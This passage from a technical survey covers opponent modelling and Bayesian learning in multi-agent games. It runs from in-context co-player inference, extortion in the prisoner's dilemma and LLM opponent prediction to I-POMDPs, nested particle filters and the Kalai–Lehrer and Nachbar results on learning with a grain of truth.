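*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader range of opponents. Its agents play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1.

Each learning agent plays half its training games against another learning agent and half against a "tabular" player. A tabular player has one probability of cooperating in the first round and another probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Every tabular player gets its own random values for these five probabilities. The agent has to work out from the history which kind of player it has met.

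Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a recurrent network to predict everything in the game, including the agent's own actions. To choose an action, the agent simulates 15 rounds ahead with the network and adjusts the network's prediction of what it would do:

$$\pi(a\mid h)\;\propto\;p(a\mid h)\,\exp\!\big(\beta\,\hat Q(h,a)\big)$$

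Here p is the predicted probability of action a, and Q̂ is its estimated return. With β = 0.01, an action whose estimated return is 10 points higher gains only about 10 per cent in relative odds. The network then trains on the resulting games, so small improvements accumulate across 30 rounds.

A PPI agent that trained only against tabular players learned to identify each one during the game and settle on a best response. Its weights did not change during play, so it adapted entirely through its memory. The meta-learning argument predicts this behavior, but Weis and colleagues did not compare the agent's return with the exact Bayes-optimal value.

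With the full training mix, both PPI and A2C agents learned to cooperate with other learning agents. In one ablation, Weis and colleagues removed the tabular players. In another, they kept the mix but told the agent at the start which kind of opponent it faced, and gave it the probabilities of any tabular player. In both ablations, learning agents ended up in mutual defection. So cooperation required both a varied set of opponents and the need to infer whom they were playing.

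Weis and colleagues attribute the cooperation to extortion. An extortioner cooperates often enough that its victim's best response is to keep cooperating, while taking the larger share of the gains. With these payoffs, an extortioner can keep its payoff at three times the victim's. If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner earns about 1.29 per round and the victim 0.43. If the victim always defects, both earn 0. Cooperating is therefore a best response to an extortioner who will never change, and even a Bayes-optimal agent would do it.

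To test this, Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had trained only against tabular players and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, scoring about 0.9 points per round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. When two PPI extortioners then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. A2C extortioners also started to cooperate, but some pairs later went back to defecting.

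The meta-learning argument does not cover the full training mix. Half of the opponents change during training, so there is no fixed prior for which the final policy could be optimal. The experiment is also small by current standards, with a network of 128 memory units and a game with two actions.

### Do language models predict their opponents?

Large language models also adapt to what they have just seen, and their training covers a huge variety of behaviour, though nobody chose this mix as a prior over opponents. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, October 2026) examines whether such models really work out how an opponent will act. Each match is 50 rounds of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins a point if both players choose the same place and loses a point otherwise, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse.

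The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew the true probability of every opponent action. Some programs followed simple rules, and others estimated the model's habits or modeled how it was learning from them. For the more sophisticated programs, the researchers also knew what the program predicted the model would do. They could therefore check the model's prediction, its choice of reply and its payoff separately. This matters because a player in a game with two actions can choose well despite predicting badly. If the opponent will pick the first place with probability 0.55, a forecast of 0.95 is far off but leads to the right reply.

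Training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on good moves raised its payoff against one of the sophisticated programs from −13.5 to 2.3 points per match as seeker, and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A variant that also learned to write out a prediction and the best reply improved in both roles. But when Xie and colleagues measured the probabilities this variant assigned to the opponent's next action, the mean squared error was 0.131, higher than the 0.052 it would have had by always answering "one half".

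Training directly on the opponent's action probabilities worked better when the model was given a description of the opponent's type and settings. Its error was 0.012 with the description but 0.052 with only the history. Further training that left out the description in half of the examples reduced the error without it to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after equally long training that always included it. This is a small-scale example of the meta-learning argument that a model learns to infer the opponent only if training requires it to.

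GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, had a similar difficulty. When Xie and colleagues gave it the exact rules by which the opponent learned, it calculated the opponent's action probability to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. Without the rules, its estimates of what the opponent expected had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for a constant guess of one half. In another test, replacing the model's estimate with the opponent's true expectation raised the share of best replies from 66.7 to 96.3 per cent.

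GPT-5.4 was thus much better at using information about its opponent than at inferring it. However, the last comparison makes the task quite easy. A seeker that expects the model to pick the first place will probably go there, so a simple rule is enough to find the right reply. That test also used only six recorded matches, and newer models may be better at inference.

### Giving a language model an explicit belief

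A language model can identify the other agent's type while policies prepared in advance choose the actions. *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) tested this in the cooking game Overcooked with five types of partner. The model receives a summary of the partner's early behaviour, typical figures for each type, and similar examples from earlier games. It then identifies a type, and the agent switches once to the stored best response to that type.

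| Kitchen layout | Accuracy: language model | Accuracy: PLASTIC | Accuracy: logistic regression | Return: language model | Return: PLASTIC | Return: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 120.8 | 119.2 | 129.6 |
| Asymmetric advantage | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 181.6 | 200.8 | 200.8 |
| Coordination ring | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 146.4 | 133.6 | 140.0 |

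The language model identified types more accurately than PLASTIC in all three kitchens, but its return was clearly lower in one. Some mistakes reduce the return more than others, because the best response to one type may also work well with another. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, had the highest or joint highest return in two kitchens, so the case for using a language model here is weak. Without the retrieved examples, the language model's accuracy was only 0.35 to 0.66.

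*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, August 2026) introduces BayesBeliefAgent, which divides the work the other way round, with a separate program keeping the belief and a language model doing the planning. The belief is about which skill the partner is currently using, such as chopping or washing dishes. The program starts from how often the partner has used each skill so far and updates the belief by Bayes' rule as the partner moves. The agent doesn't know how the partner carries out a skill, so it assumes the partner would move as the agent itself would.

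The language model receives this belief as input when it chooses the agent's next skill, and the belief also determines when the model has to plan again. If the agent has been confident about the partner's skill for a while and the partner's movements then become improbable under that skill, the agent stops what it is doing and requests a new plan from the model. The aim is to close what Goel and colleagues call the belief-action gap, the share of decisions in which the agent has correctly identified the partner's skill but still does something that doesn't complement it.

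They tested the agent with 12 partners from three groups, one specialising in logistics, one in cooking and one in sourcing ingredients. The table shows average rewards in two of the three kitchens. ProAgent is an earlier language-model planner, and both planners use GPT-4o here. GAMMA and TALENTS are networks trained by reinforcement learning to work with unfamiliar partners.

| Kitchen and partners | ProAgent | BayesBeliefAgent | GAMMA | TALENTS |
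|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | 732 | 1,533 | 1,189 | 1,212 |
| Open, cooking | 388 | 337 | 360 | 398 |
| Open, sourcing | 549 | 1,420 | 692 | 1,101 |
| Ring, logistics | 313 | 663 | 1,124 | 1,019 |
| Ring, cooking | 161 | 231 | 649 | 935 |
| Ring, sourcing | 271 | 506 | 864 | 1,237 |

In the open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent and ProAgent identified the partner's skill about equally often (79 and 78 per cent of the time), but the belief-action gap was 20 per cent for BayesBeliefAgent and 41 per cent for ProAgent. With logistics partners in that kitchen, the agent earned a reward of 1,405 when it used the belief only to trigger new plans, 1,190 when it used the belief only as information for the language model, and 1,080 when it used the belief for neither. The pattern was less consistent in the ring kitchen, where the agent without any belief had the highest average with sourcing partners.

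The belief mainly reduces the number of calls to the language model. With logistics partners in the open kitchen, an agent that replanned every ten steps earned 1,490, which differs from BayesBeliefAgent's result by well within the variation between runs. However, it replanned 43 times per game, compared with twice for BayesBeliefAgent. With cooking partners in the same kitchen, the ten-step rule earned 515 and BayesBeliefAgent earned 337.

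BayesBeliefAgent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, but it is not designed to play even approximately Bayes-optimally. It has no way to calculate what an action would reveal about the partner, and the quality of its plans depends on the language model. In the third kitchen, where neither player can finish a dish alone, it averaged at most 45 points with either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. The better of the two trained networks beat both versions in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, though by only 3 points in one of those seven. The networks had to be trained in the game beforehand, whereas the language model was used without further training.

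## What if the other agents model the agent in return?

Other drivers and players also form expectations about the agent. The definition of Bayes-optimal play already allows for this, because another agent's type may include a rule for learning about the agent. An optimal plan therefore accounts for how the agent's moves will change the other agent's behaviour.

In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver earns 8 for going straight while the other swerves, 0 for swerving alone, 1 if both swerve and −1 if neither does. Suppose the other driver is a learner. After n rounds in which the agent has swerved w times, the learner estimates the agent's probability of swerving as (w + 1)/(n + 2) and picks the action with the higher expected payoff in the next round. With these payoffs, it swerves only if its estimate is below 1/8. The estimate starts at 1/2, so the learner goes straight at first. If the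 agent goes straight every time, the estimate falls to 1/9 after seven rounds, and the learner swerves from round eight onwards.

With γ = 0.9, the agent loses 5.2 points in the seven crashes and gains 38.3 in the later rounds, for a total of about 33. An agent that assumed the learner's early behaviour was permanent would swerve forever and earn nothing. The extortioners that Weis and colleagues trained also exploited their opponents' tendency to adapt.

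A designer can write a learner this simple by hand, but this is harder for an opponent that plans ahead, has private information and considers what the agent may be thinking. The designer can instead describe what such an opponent believes and wants, and calculate its policy from that.

### The interactive POMDP

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first appeared in 2005) defines a planning problem of this kind, the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP). Its hidden state consists of the state of the world, s, and a model of the other agent. Some models are plain rules, such as "choose at random" or a finite automaton. Others consist of a belief and a "frame", which lists the other agent's possible actions and observations, its understanding of the game, its rewards and how far ahead it plans. To predict such an agent's actions, the planner solves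 the planning problem from that agent's point of view.

The other agent may also have beliefs about the planner, so beliefs come in levels. A level-0 belief assigns probabilities only to states of the world. A level-1 belief assigns probabilities to pairs of a state and a level-0 model of the other agent, and a level-2 belief also allows level-1 models in those pairs.

Suppose the agent takes action a and observes x, while the other agent takes action o and observes y. If β is the other agent's belief and everything else about it is known, the agent's new belief is

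$$b'(s',\beta')\;\propto\;\sum_{s,\beta}b(s,\beta)\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid\beta)\,T(s'\mid s,a,o)\,\Pr(x\mid s',a,o)\!\!\sum_{y\,:\,\beta\to\beta'}\!\!\Pr(y\mid s',a,o)$$

The last sum covers every observation y that would change the other agent's belief from β to β′. So the agent has to work out what the other agent would do, what it might then see, and what it would conclude. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can see or alter another's model directly, so an agent can change the other's beliefs only through actions whose effects the other can see or hear.

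Planning works as before, using the Bellman equation over beliefs, except that b now covers the other agent's belief too.

### Two listeners and a tiger

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the method with a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. In each round, each player opens a door or listens. A player receives −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other, and −1 for listening. A listener hears a growl from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. If anyone opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door for the next round.

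Suppose neither player knows where the tiger is, and the agent knows that the other player doesn't know. The agent first solves the other player's problem. At even odds, opening a door is far too risky, so the other player will listen. The agent also listens, and hears a growl from the left. It does not know what the other player heard, so it considers both possibilities.

| Tiger | Other player heard | Other player's belief in "left" | Agent's probability for this case |
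|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| Left | Right | 0.15 | 0.1275 |
| Right | Left | 0.85 | 0.0225 |
| Right | Right | 0.15 | 0.1275 |

The agent is now 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, and 74.5 per cent sure that the other player also thinks the left is more likely. If the other player considers only its next payoff, it opens a door only when it is more than 90 per cent sure where the tiger is, so it listens again. Suppose the agent then hears a second growl from the left. There is a 70 per cent chance that the other player has also heard two growls from the left and is about to open the right-hand door, and a 4 per cent chance that it has heard two from the right and is about to open the left-hand door. Opening either door would move the tiger and make everything the agent has heard out of date, so the agent has a reason not to wait for a third growl.

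A level-0 agent can't make this prediction. It treats the other player as noise, and in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's version it assumes in every round that each door will open with probability 0.1. In one of their examples with two rounds left, a level-1 agent instead predicts that the other player will listen with probability 0.966. They find that the level-1 agent's expected return equals the level-0 agent's in a one-round game and is higher in games of two or three rounds. But they calculate each return under that agent's own model of the other player, so the comparison doesn't show how much more the level-1 agent would earn against the same opponent.

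### Why the recursion has to stop

In the tiger game, a single number describes a level-0 belief. A level-1 belief needs a curve for each position of the tiger, showing how likely each possible level-0 belief is. A level-2 belief is a distribution over pairs of such curves, and no fixed number of parameters can describe every such distribution. If the levels go on forever, a program can approach the optimal plan but never finish computing it, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop at a finite level.

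The lowest level then needs an assumption that does not refer to anyone's reasoning. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use fixed probabilities for the other agent's actions, while a level-0 agent in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) ignores the other agent. All higher levels depend on this choice. In the example above, the other player allowed for a 20 per cent chance that the agent would open a door, although the agent was certain to listen. As a result, the other player was 95 per cent sure after two growls from the same side, when 97 per cent would have been correct. Both figures are above 90 per cent, so the error did not matter here, but a noisier assumption could have kept the other player listening.

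If each model at one level considers M models at the level below, solving a level-l problem means solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With M = 10, that is about 100 POMDPs at level 2 and 100,000 at level 5. The count is lower if all the models at a level share one list of lower-level models, because a program can then solve each model once and reuse the answer.

An ordinary POMDP is an I-POMDP in which the other agent has no effect, so I-POMDPs inherit the hardness results for POMDPs. They are PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon and undecidable over an infinite one. Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, note that the finite-horizon analysis treats the level as fixed. If the level is part of the input, one more binary digit can roughly double it and so square the number of POMDPs to solve. The running time then grows doubly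 exponentially with the length of the input. They call this evaluation preliminary because it covers the obvious algorithm and does not prove that a faster one is impossible. This growth also matters little in practice because designers rarely use more than a few levels.

More seriously, they suspect that for every finite level there is some problem in which stopping there loses arbitrarily much compared with the optimum. They leave this question open, and note that nobody has bounded the error from considering only a limited number of models.

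### Nested particles and nested trees

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, replace the exact belief with a sample. Each particle includes the other agent's belief, which at level 2 is itself a set of particles. Their interactive particle filter updates N particles as follows:

1. For each particle, solve the other agent's model to predict its action, and draw the next state.
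2. Make one copy of the particle for each observation the other agent might have received, and update the other agent's belief in each copy. If that belief is itself nested, run the whole filter again one level down.
3. Weight each copy by the probability of the other agent's observation and of the agent's own.
4. Draw N new particles in proportion to the weights.

The result approaches the exact belief as N grows. The table shows how long one update took on computers from the 2000s. In the third problem, a drone searches a 3-by-3 grid for a target that may move to avoid it.

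| Problem | States of the world | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 0.33 seconds (1,000 particles) | 11 min 41 s (1,000 particles) |
| Machine maintenance | 3 | 0.93 seconds (1,000 particles) | 8 min 27 s (1,000 particles) |
| Drone search | 36 | 5.3 seconds (1,000 particles) | 11 min 10 s (200 particles) |

Moving from level 1 to level 2 made the belief update in the tiger problem about 2,100 times slower, because each of the 1,000 particles then had 1,000 particles of its own. The particle filter was still faster than a regular grid of beliefs, which took 85 seconds at level 1 and 77 minutes at level 2.

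The filter doesn't reduce the number of futures the agent has to plan for. In the tiger game, there are three actions and six possible observations, so each belief leads to 18 new ones at the next step, and there are more than 100,000 by the fifth step. At level 1, the planner ran out of memory beyond four steps. When Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz had it consider only a sample of the possible observations, it reached seven steps in about 12 minutes. In the drone problem, four steps took two hours.

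They also prove an error bound for level 1. For a two-step tiger plan with 1,000 particles, the bound is 41.5 points, though they observed no loss. They found no useful bound for deeper levels, where a small error in the estimate of the other agent's belief can reverse its predicted action. In the tiger game, for example, a player listens when 89 per cent sure of the tiger's location but opens a door when 91 per cent sure.

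Hoang and Low used a different simplification in *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013). Their planner predicts the other agent's actions as if that agent could see the whole state, which reduces the computation to polynomial time. They show that this works well when the other agent has accurate sensors. It would fail badly in the tiger game, because the planner would assume the other player can see the tiger and so predict that it never listens.

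Nested tree search avoids that assumption. Schwartz (2023), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems*, summarises a planner called I-NTMCP, which he developed with Ruijia Zhou and Hanna Kurniawati. It builds a separate search tree for each level of reasoning, and each tree holds an approximately optimal policy for an agent at that level. To save time, the planner computes the other agent's policy only in the situations that matter for its current decision. It found substantially better policies than *Interactive POMDP Lite* and was, in the best case, more than 50 times faster. It also handled a problem with over 88,000 states, and much deeper reasoning than earlier planners. However, Schwartz acknowledges that the other agent's level must be given to the planner.

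### Opponents that use Bayesian reasoning

An agent can also reason about its opponent's beliefs at a coarser scale, by predicting which policy the opponent will choose for a whole game instead of predicting each move. Yang and colleagues built Bayes-ToMoP to do this. Earlier methods assumed that an opponent switches randomly among fixed policies, but a more sophisticated opponent may predict the agent's policy and respond to it.

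Bayes-ToMoP keeps two beliefs. One is about the opponent's policy, and the other is about what the opponent expects the agent to play. Before each game, it uses the second belief to work out which policy ĵ the opponent would choose, and then shifts weight towards that policy:

$$\hat b(j)=(1-c)\,b(j)+c\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,j=\hat\jmath\,]$$

The last factor is 1 for the predicted policy and 0 for the others. The confidence c starts at 0.3, so if the agent considers six policies equally likely and predicts one of them, that policy's probability rises from 0.17 to 0.42. The agent plays a stored response to the adjusted belief and updates both beliefs from the result. It raises c while its win rate holds steady or improves, and lowers c when the win rate drops. If the win rate falls to 70 per cent or below, the agent turns the prediction off, or back on if it was already off.

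The table shows win rates in soccer against an opponent that uses policy reuse, one that switches policies at random, and one that alternates between the two. Deep BPR+ extends policy reuse by learning from the opponent's past behaviour. DRON is a neural network with separate parts for different kinds of opponent.

| Method | Uses policy reuse | Switches at random | Alternates |
|---|---|---|---|
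| Policy reuse | 49.8% | 99.4% | 66.3% |
| Deep BPR+ | 71.6% | 99.5% | 78.9% |
| DRON | 74.8% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

Yang and colleagues tested Bayes-ToMoP under nearly ideal conditions. It was given the opponent's policies and how well each performed, and the reasoning opponent chose among them by exactly the rule Bayes-ToMoP assumed. When Bayes-ToMoP played against itself, neither side gained an advantage. Yang and colleagues also prove that it identifies the opponent's strategy with probability one, but the proof covers only opponents that keep a single known policy. For opponents that keep adjusting their choice of policy, the evidence is experimental.

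The confidence c is also a rule of thumb, not a probability. A fully Bayesian agent would treat an agent that reasons about it and an agent that switches at random as two types, and update its belief about which one it faces.

### How much depth pays

In these soccer games, one extra level of reasoning raised the win rate by 50 percentage points against an opponent that reasoned and lowered it by about one point against an opponent that didn't. Further levels may add little. Yang and colleagues stopped at one level above ordinary policy reuse, citing simulations by de Weerd and others in which reasoning beyond level 2 brought no further benefit. They also report that de Weerd's agents did well only when they reasoned exactly one level deeper than their opponents.

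Rock-paper-scissors shows why more depth can hurt. Suppose a level-0 player always plays rock. A level-1 player then plays paper, a level-2 player plays scissors, and a level-3 player plays rock again. The level-2 player always beats a level-1 player but always loses to a level-0 player, because it overestimates that opponent's level. The error is less harmful in a game where each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. If level-0 players average 50, the next four levels guess about 33, 22, 15 and 10, so each additional level changes the guess less.

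An agent that is unsure of its opponent's level can assign a probability to each level. If the rock-paper-scissors opponent is at level 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each win is worth 1 point and each loss −1, paper earns 0.3 points on average, rock −0.1 and scissors −0.2, so the agent should play paper. The opponent's first throw will reveal its level.

This works only if the true level is on the list, and an agent that considers only levels below its own leaves out opponents like itself. Suppose each driver in Chicken thinks the other is either the learner described earlier or a stubborn driver who never swerves. Compared with always swerving, going straight for eight rounds and then switching to swerving if the other has not swerved loses 5.7 points against the stubborn driver and gains 33 against the learner, so it is better if the probability of a learner is above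 about 15 per cent. If both drivers follow this plan, they crash eight times, and neither sees a sign of a mistake before round eight, because a learner would also have gone straight until then. Each then decides that the other is stubborn, and both swerve in round nine. Neither type would have played that sequence, so each driver has now ruled out every type on its list.

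## Can the prior contain the truth when every agent is learning?

The two drivers in Chicken went wrong because neither had the other's real policy on its list. Adding the missing policy to each list would not fix this. Each driver would plan differently with a longer list, so the policy just added to the other driver's list would already be out of date.

A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the policies the other players use. A designer can achieve this against fixed programs by adding types to the prior. If every player plans against a prior, each player's policy depends on its own prior, so each prior must give positive probability to the policies that the other players derive from theirs.

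### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer study a repeated game that never ends. All players know their own payoffs, see every past action, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and play a best response. One further condition links their beliefs to reality. Let μ be the true probability distribution over complete courses of play, and let μᵢ be the distribution that player i expects, given its prior and its own policy. The condition, called absolute continuity, is

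$$\mu(A)>0\;\Rightarrow\;\mu_i(A)>0\qquad\text{for every event }A$$

Player i may think the true course of play very unlikely but must not rule it out. The condition also covers events that depend on the whole infinite future. For example, someone who is certain that a fair coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time violates the condition, because they give every finite sequence of tosses a positive probability but give zero probability to a long-run share of heads of one half.

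A grain of truth is enough to satisfy it. If the prior gives the others' true policies a probability of λ, then

$$\mu_i=\lambda\,\mu+(1-\lambda)\,\nu$$

where ν is the average forecast of all the other policies in the prior. As Levy (2014), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, restates the theorem, for any ε above zero there is almost surely a round after which the probabilities of all future events are within ε of those under some ε-equilibrium. An ε-equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain more than ε by switching.

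The proof begins with the players' forecasts. Player i's predicted probability for any history is at least λ times the true one, which limits how often its forecasts can be wrong. If the error in each round is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities of the next move, then

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\text{error}_t]\;\le\;\ln(1/\lambda)$$

With λ = 0.001, the limit is about 6.9. Predicting that a driver will yield with probability 0.5 when the true probability is 0.8 is an error of about 0.19, so the player can make this mistake in at most about 36 rounds on average. In 1962, Blackwell and Dubins proved the stronger result that absolute continuity alone ensures that forecasts of the entire future, not only of the next move, become accurate.

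The second part of the proof concerns the players' choices. Each player's policy is a best response to its own forecast, which is now nearly correct about what will happen but may still be wrong about what would happen if the player deviated. The proof therefore constructs new policies in which the others respond to a player's deviation as that player expected. These policies produce the same course of play as the original ones, and no player can gain much by deviating from it.

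The players' real policies need not be an equilibrium, even when both priors contain the truth. Suppose two players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma always cooperate, and each believes that the other is a grim trigger with probability 0.6 and an unconditional cooperator with probability 0.4. With γ = 0.9, cooperating is the best response to these beliefs, as in the earlier grim-trigger game. The players predict every move correctly, yet each could earn 50 points instead of 30 by always defecting. Their play looks the same as that of two grim triggers, who are in equilibrium, and because neither player defects, neither finds out how the other would respond to a defection.

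Play also need not settle on one equilibrium and may move between several. The theorem doesn't guarantee exact equilibria either. Levy constructs a game with six players whose priors contain a grain of truth, but whose play remains statistically distinguishable from every exact equilibrium forever. On rare occasions, four of the players randomise and slightly misjudge what a fifth will do. A belief error of one in a trillion shifts their own action probabilities by one in ten thousand. The belief errors shrink fast enough to preserve the grain of truth, but the resulting shifts in behaviour shrink so slowly that they remain detectable. The example depends on carefully chosen payoffs, and Levy leaves open whether typical games behave this way.

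### Priors that exclude the players' own best responses

The theorem assumes a grain of truth but does not show where one would come from. A prior broad enough to learn every policy would provide one, but Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that no such prior exists. For any forecasting method, there is an opponent who plays left whenever the forecast gives left a probability of at most one half, and plays right otherwise. Against this opponent, the forecast is wrong by at least one half in every round.

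Every prior must therefore exclude some possibilities, which may include what the other player will actually do. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose each player starts out believing that the other is tossing a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Unless a player's forecast is exactly one half, its best response is to choose one side with certainty. So neither player is tossing a coin, though each is sure that the other is. Their forecasts approach one half as the game goes on, although anyone who knew their rules could predict nearly every move.

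Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves that this conflict is general. Take a set of policies that the players consider possible, and suppose that it should meet three conditions:

- Each player can learn to predict play whenever both use policies from the set.
- Each player has a best response, or something arbitrarily close to one, in the set.
- The set is diverse. If it contains a policy for one player, it also contains simple variants for the other, such as the same rule with the actions renamed, and every randomising policy has a deterministic counterpart.

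In a large class of games, no set meets all three. Nachbar's proof uses what he calls an evil twin. For any deterministic policy in matching pennies, the other player can use a twin that computes the policy's next move from the history and plays the winning reply. The original policy then loses a point every round, although tossing a fair coin would lose nothing on average. A player who learned to predict the twin would abandon the original policy, so that policy can be a best response only if the player cannot learn to predict the twin from its prior. But the twin is hardly more complicated than the original, so a diverse set that contains one also contains the other.

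Randomising does not avoid the problem, because if a randomising policy is a best response, so is every deterministic policy it might produce, and each of those has a twin. The 2003 paper extends the argument to players who only come close to optimising.

Limits on complexity produce diverse sets of this kind, such as all policies that remember at most five rounds, all finite automata or all computer programs. A player who could learn to predict every policy with five rounds of memory would need more than five rounds of memory to make full use of its predictions. An opponent with the same prior would not expect a policy with that much memory. In the published version of the earlier paper, Nachbar (1997) concludes that each player chooses a policy that the other was certain it would not use.

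Learning can still succeed. For example, two players who start with correct beliefs about each other's equilibrium policies predict each other perfectly. Nachbar objects that such beliefs already contain much of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain.

### Rational players who never learn to predict

Nachbar's result depends on what counts as a diverse set of policies. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, need no diversity condition. Their players may hold any prior, use any learning rule based on observed actions, and plan as far ahead as they like.

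Foster and Young start with matching pennies and add a small random amount to each payoff. Nature draws these amounts once, before play begins, and each player sees only its own. They illustrate this with prizes such as ice cream and milkshakes, where the other player doesn't know exactly how much the prize is worth to the winner.

Suppose both players could predict each other's next move well. If one were certain to play heads, the other would know and respond with certainty too. No pair of certain moves suits both players, so both must be randomising. A player who optimises exactly will randomise only if its two actions are equally good. Suppose the player who wants the coins to differ gets 1.02 points for winning with heads instead of 1. Its two actions are equally good only if it assigns a probability of exactly 2.02/4.02, or about 0.5025, to the other player choosing heads.

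That coincidence has probability zero. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, so the player can make at most about a million different predictions. The random payoffs can take any value in a continuous range, and almost none of these values matches a prediction exactly. The same argument holds in every round, so at least one player always predicts badly.

This argument applies to players who care only about the next round. Players who look ahead might be indifferent between long plans instead of single moves, and Foster and Young give a longer proof that this also has probability zero. They conclude that, if the random amounts are small enough, it is almost certain that some player never learns to predict and that play never comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses all the actions.

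Kalai and Lehrer had a more optimistic result for unknown payoffs. If players begin in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, they eventually play as if they knew one another's payoffs. But Levy states this result for a discrete set of possible payoffs, so a prior can give the true ones positive probability, which it can't do with Foster and Young's continuous payoffs.

Exact optimisation is important to their result because it forces a player to choose one action even when the other is only a billionth of a point worse. A player who treats nearly equal actions as equal could randomise between them without their payoffs being exactly equal. An outside observer may also miss the failure, because in matching pennies the average frequencies of heads and tails can approach equilibrium even though the players never predict each other's next move.

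### Learning only what good play produces

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar's requirement is too strong. Nachbar's players must be able to predict play under every pair of policies in the set, including pairs that no sensible players would use. Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion requires accurate forecasts only for the play that results when both players respond well to their beliefs.

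The difference matters in coordination games. Suppose two drivers each earn 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. The evil twin of a driver who always keeps left is one who always keeps right. But this twin also earns nothing, and would change sides if it learned to predict the first driver. A prior can therefore ignore it. A twin causes trouble only if it harms the other player while doing well itself, as the winning player does in matching pennies. Norman calls such a twin an evil genius.

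Three payoffs show which games are affected. For a player with payoff u, action a and an opponent's action o, they are

$$M=\max_a\min_o u(a,o),\qquad m=\min_{\beta}\max_a \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\beta}[u(a,o)],\qquad M^*=\max_a\min_{o\in BR(a)}u(a,o)$$

M is the highest payoff a player can guarantee with a fixed action. The minmax payoff m is the most the player can earn by responding to the opponent's most harmful probabilities β. M* is like M, except that the opponent may only choose from BR(a), its best responses to the player's action a. Nachbar's impossibility result holds at every level of patience if M is below m for both players. Norman proves a similar result for the weaker kind of learning, but only if M* is below m for both players and they are impatient enough.

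| Game | M | m | M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Choosing a side of the road | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chicken | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Matching pennies fails both tests, while choosing a side of the road fails only Nachbar's. Chicken passes both, but a separate part of Nachbar's theorem applies to it when players are very impatient. The prisoner's dilemma avoids the problem entirely, because a player who cares only about the present can always defect, whatever it believes, and any reasonable set of policies includes that simple one.

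Passing these tests removes an obstacle to learning but does not guarantee it. Norman also proves that play eventually resembles an approximate equilibrium if the players respond nearly optimally and can learn to predict the resulting play. He then gives a coordination game in which this happens. Each player knows a limit on how many rounds the other remembers, and considers all policies within that limit equally likely. Norman constructs nearly optimal policies under which the players randomise until their actions match, and then keep matching.

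The example is more natural than one that starts in equilibrium, because the prior favours no particular outcome. But Norman's proof requires the players to know a limit on each other's memory, and it shows only that some nearly optimal policies learn successfully.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Another approach is to look for a set of policies that contains the best response to any prior over the set. The set of all computer programs lacks this property. Nachbar and Zame found that some programs have no computable best response, so an optimal player may fall outside the set that its opponent considers.

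*Reflective oracles* were designed to close this gap. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer by itself. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether another program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if the other program consults the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A definite answer would be wrong either way. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Two players of matching pennies who query the oracle about each other also end up choosing heads and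 tails with equal probability.

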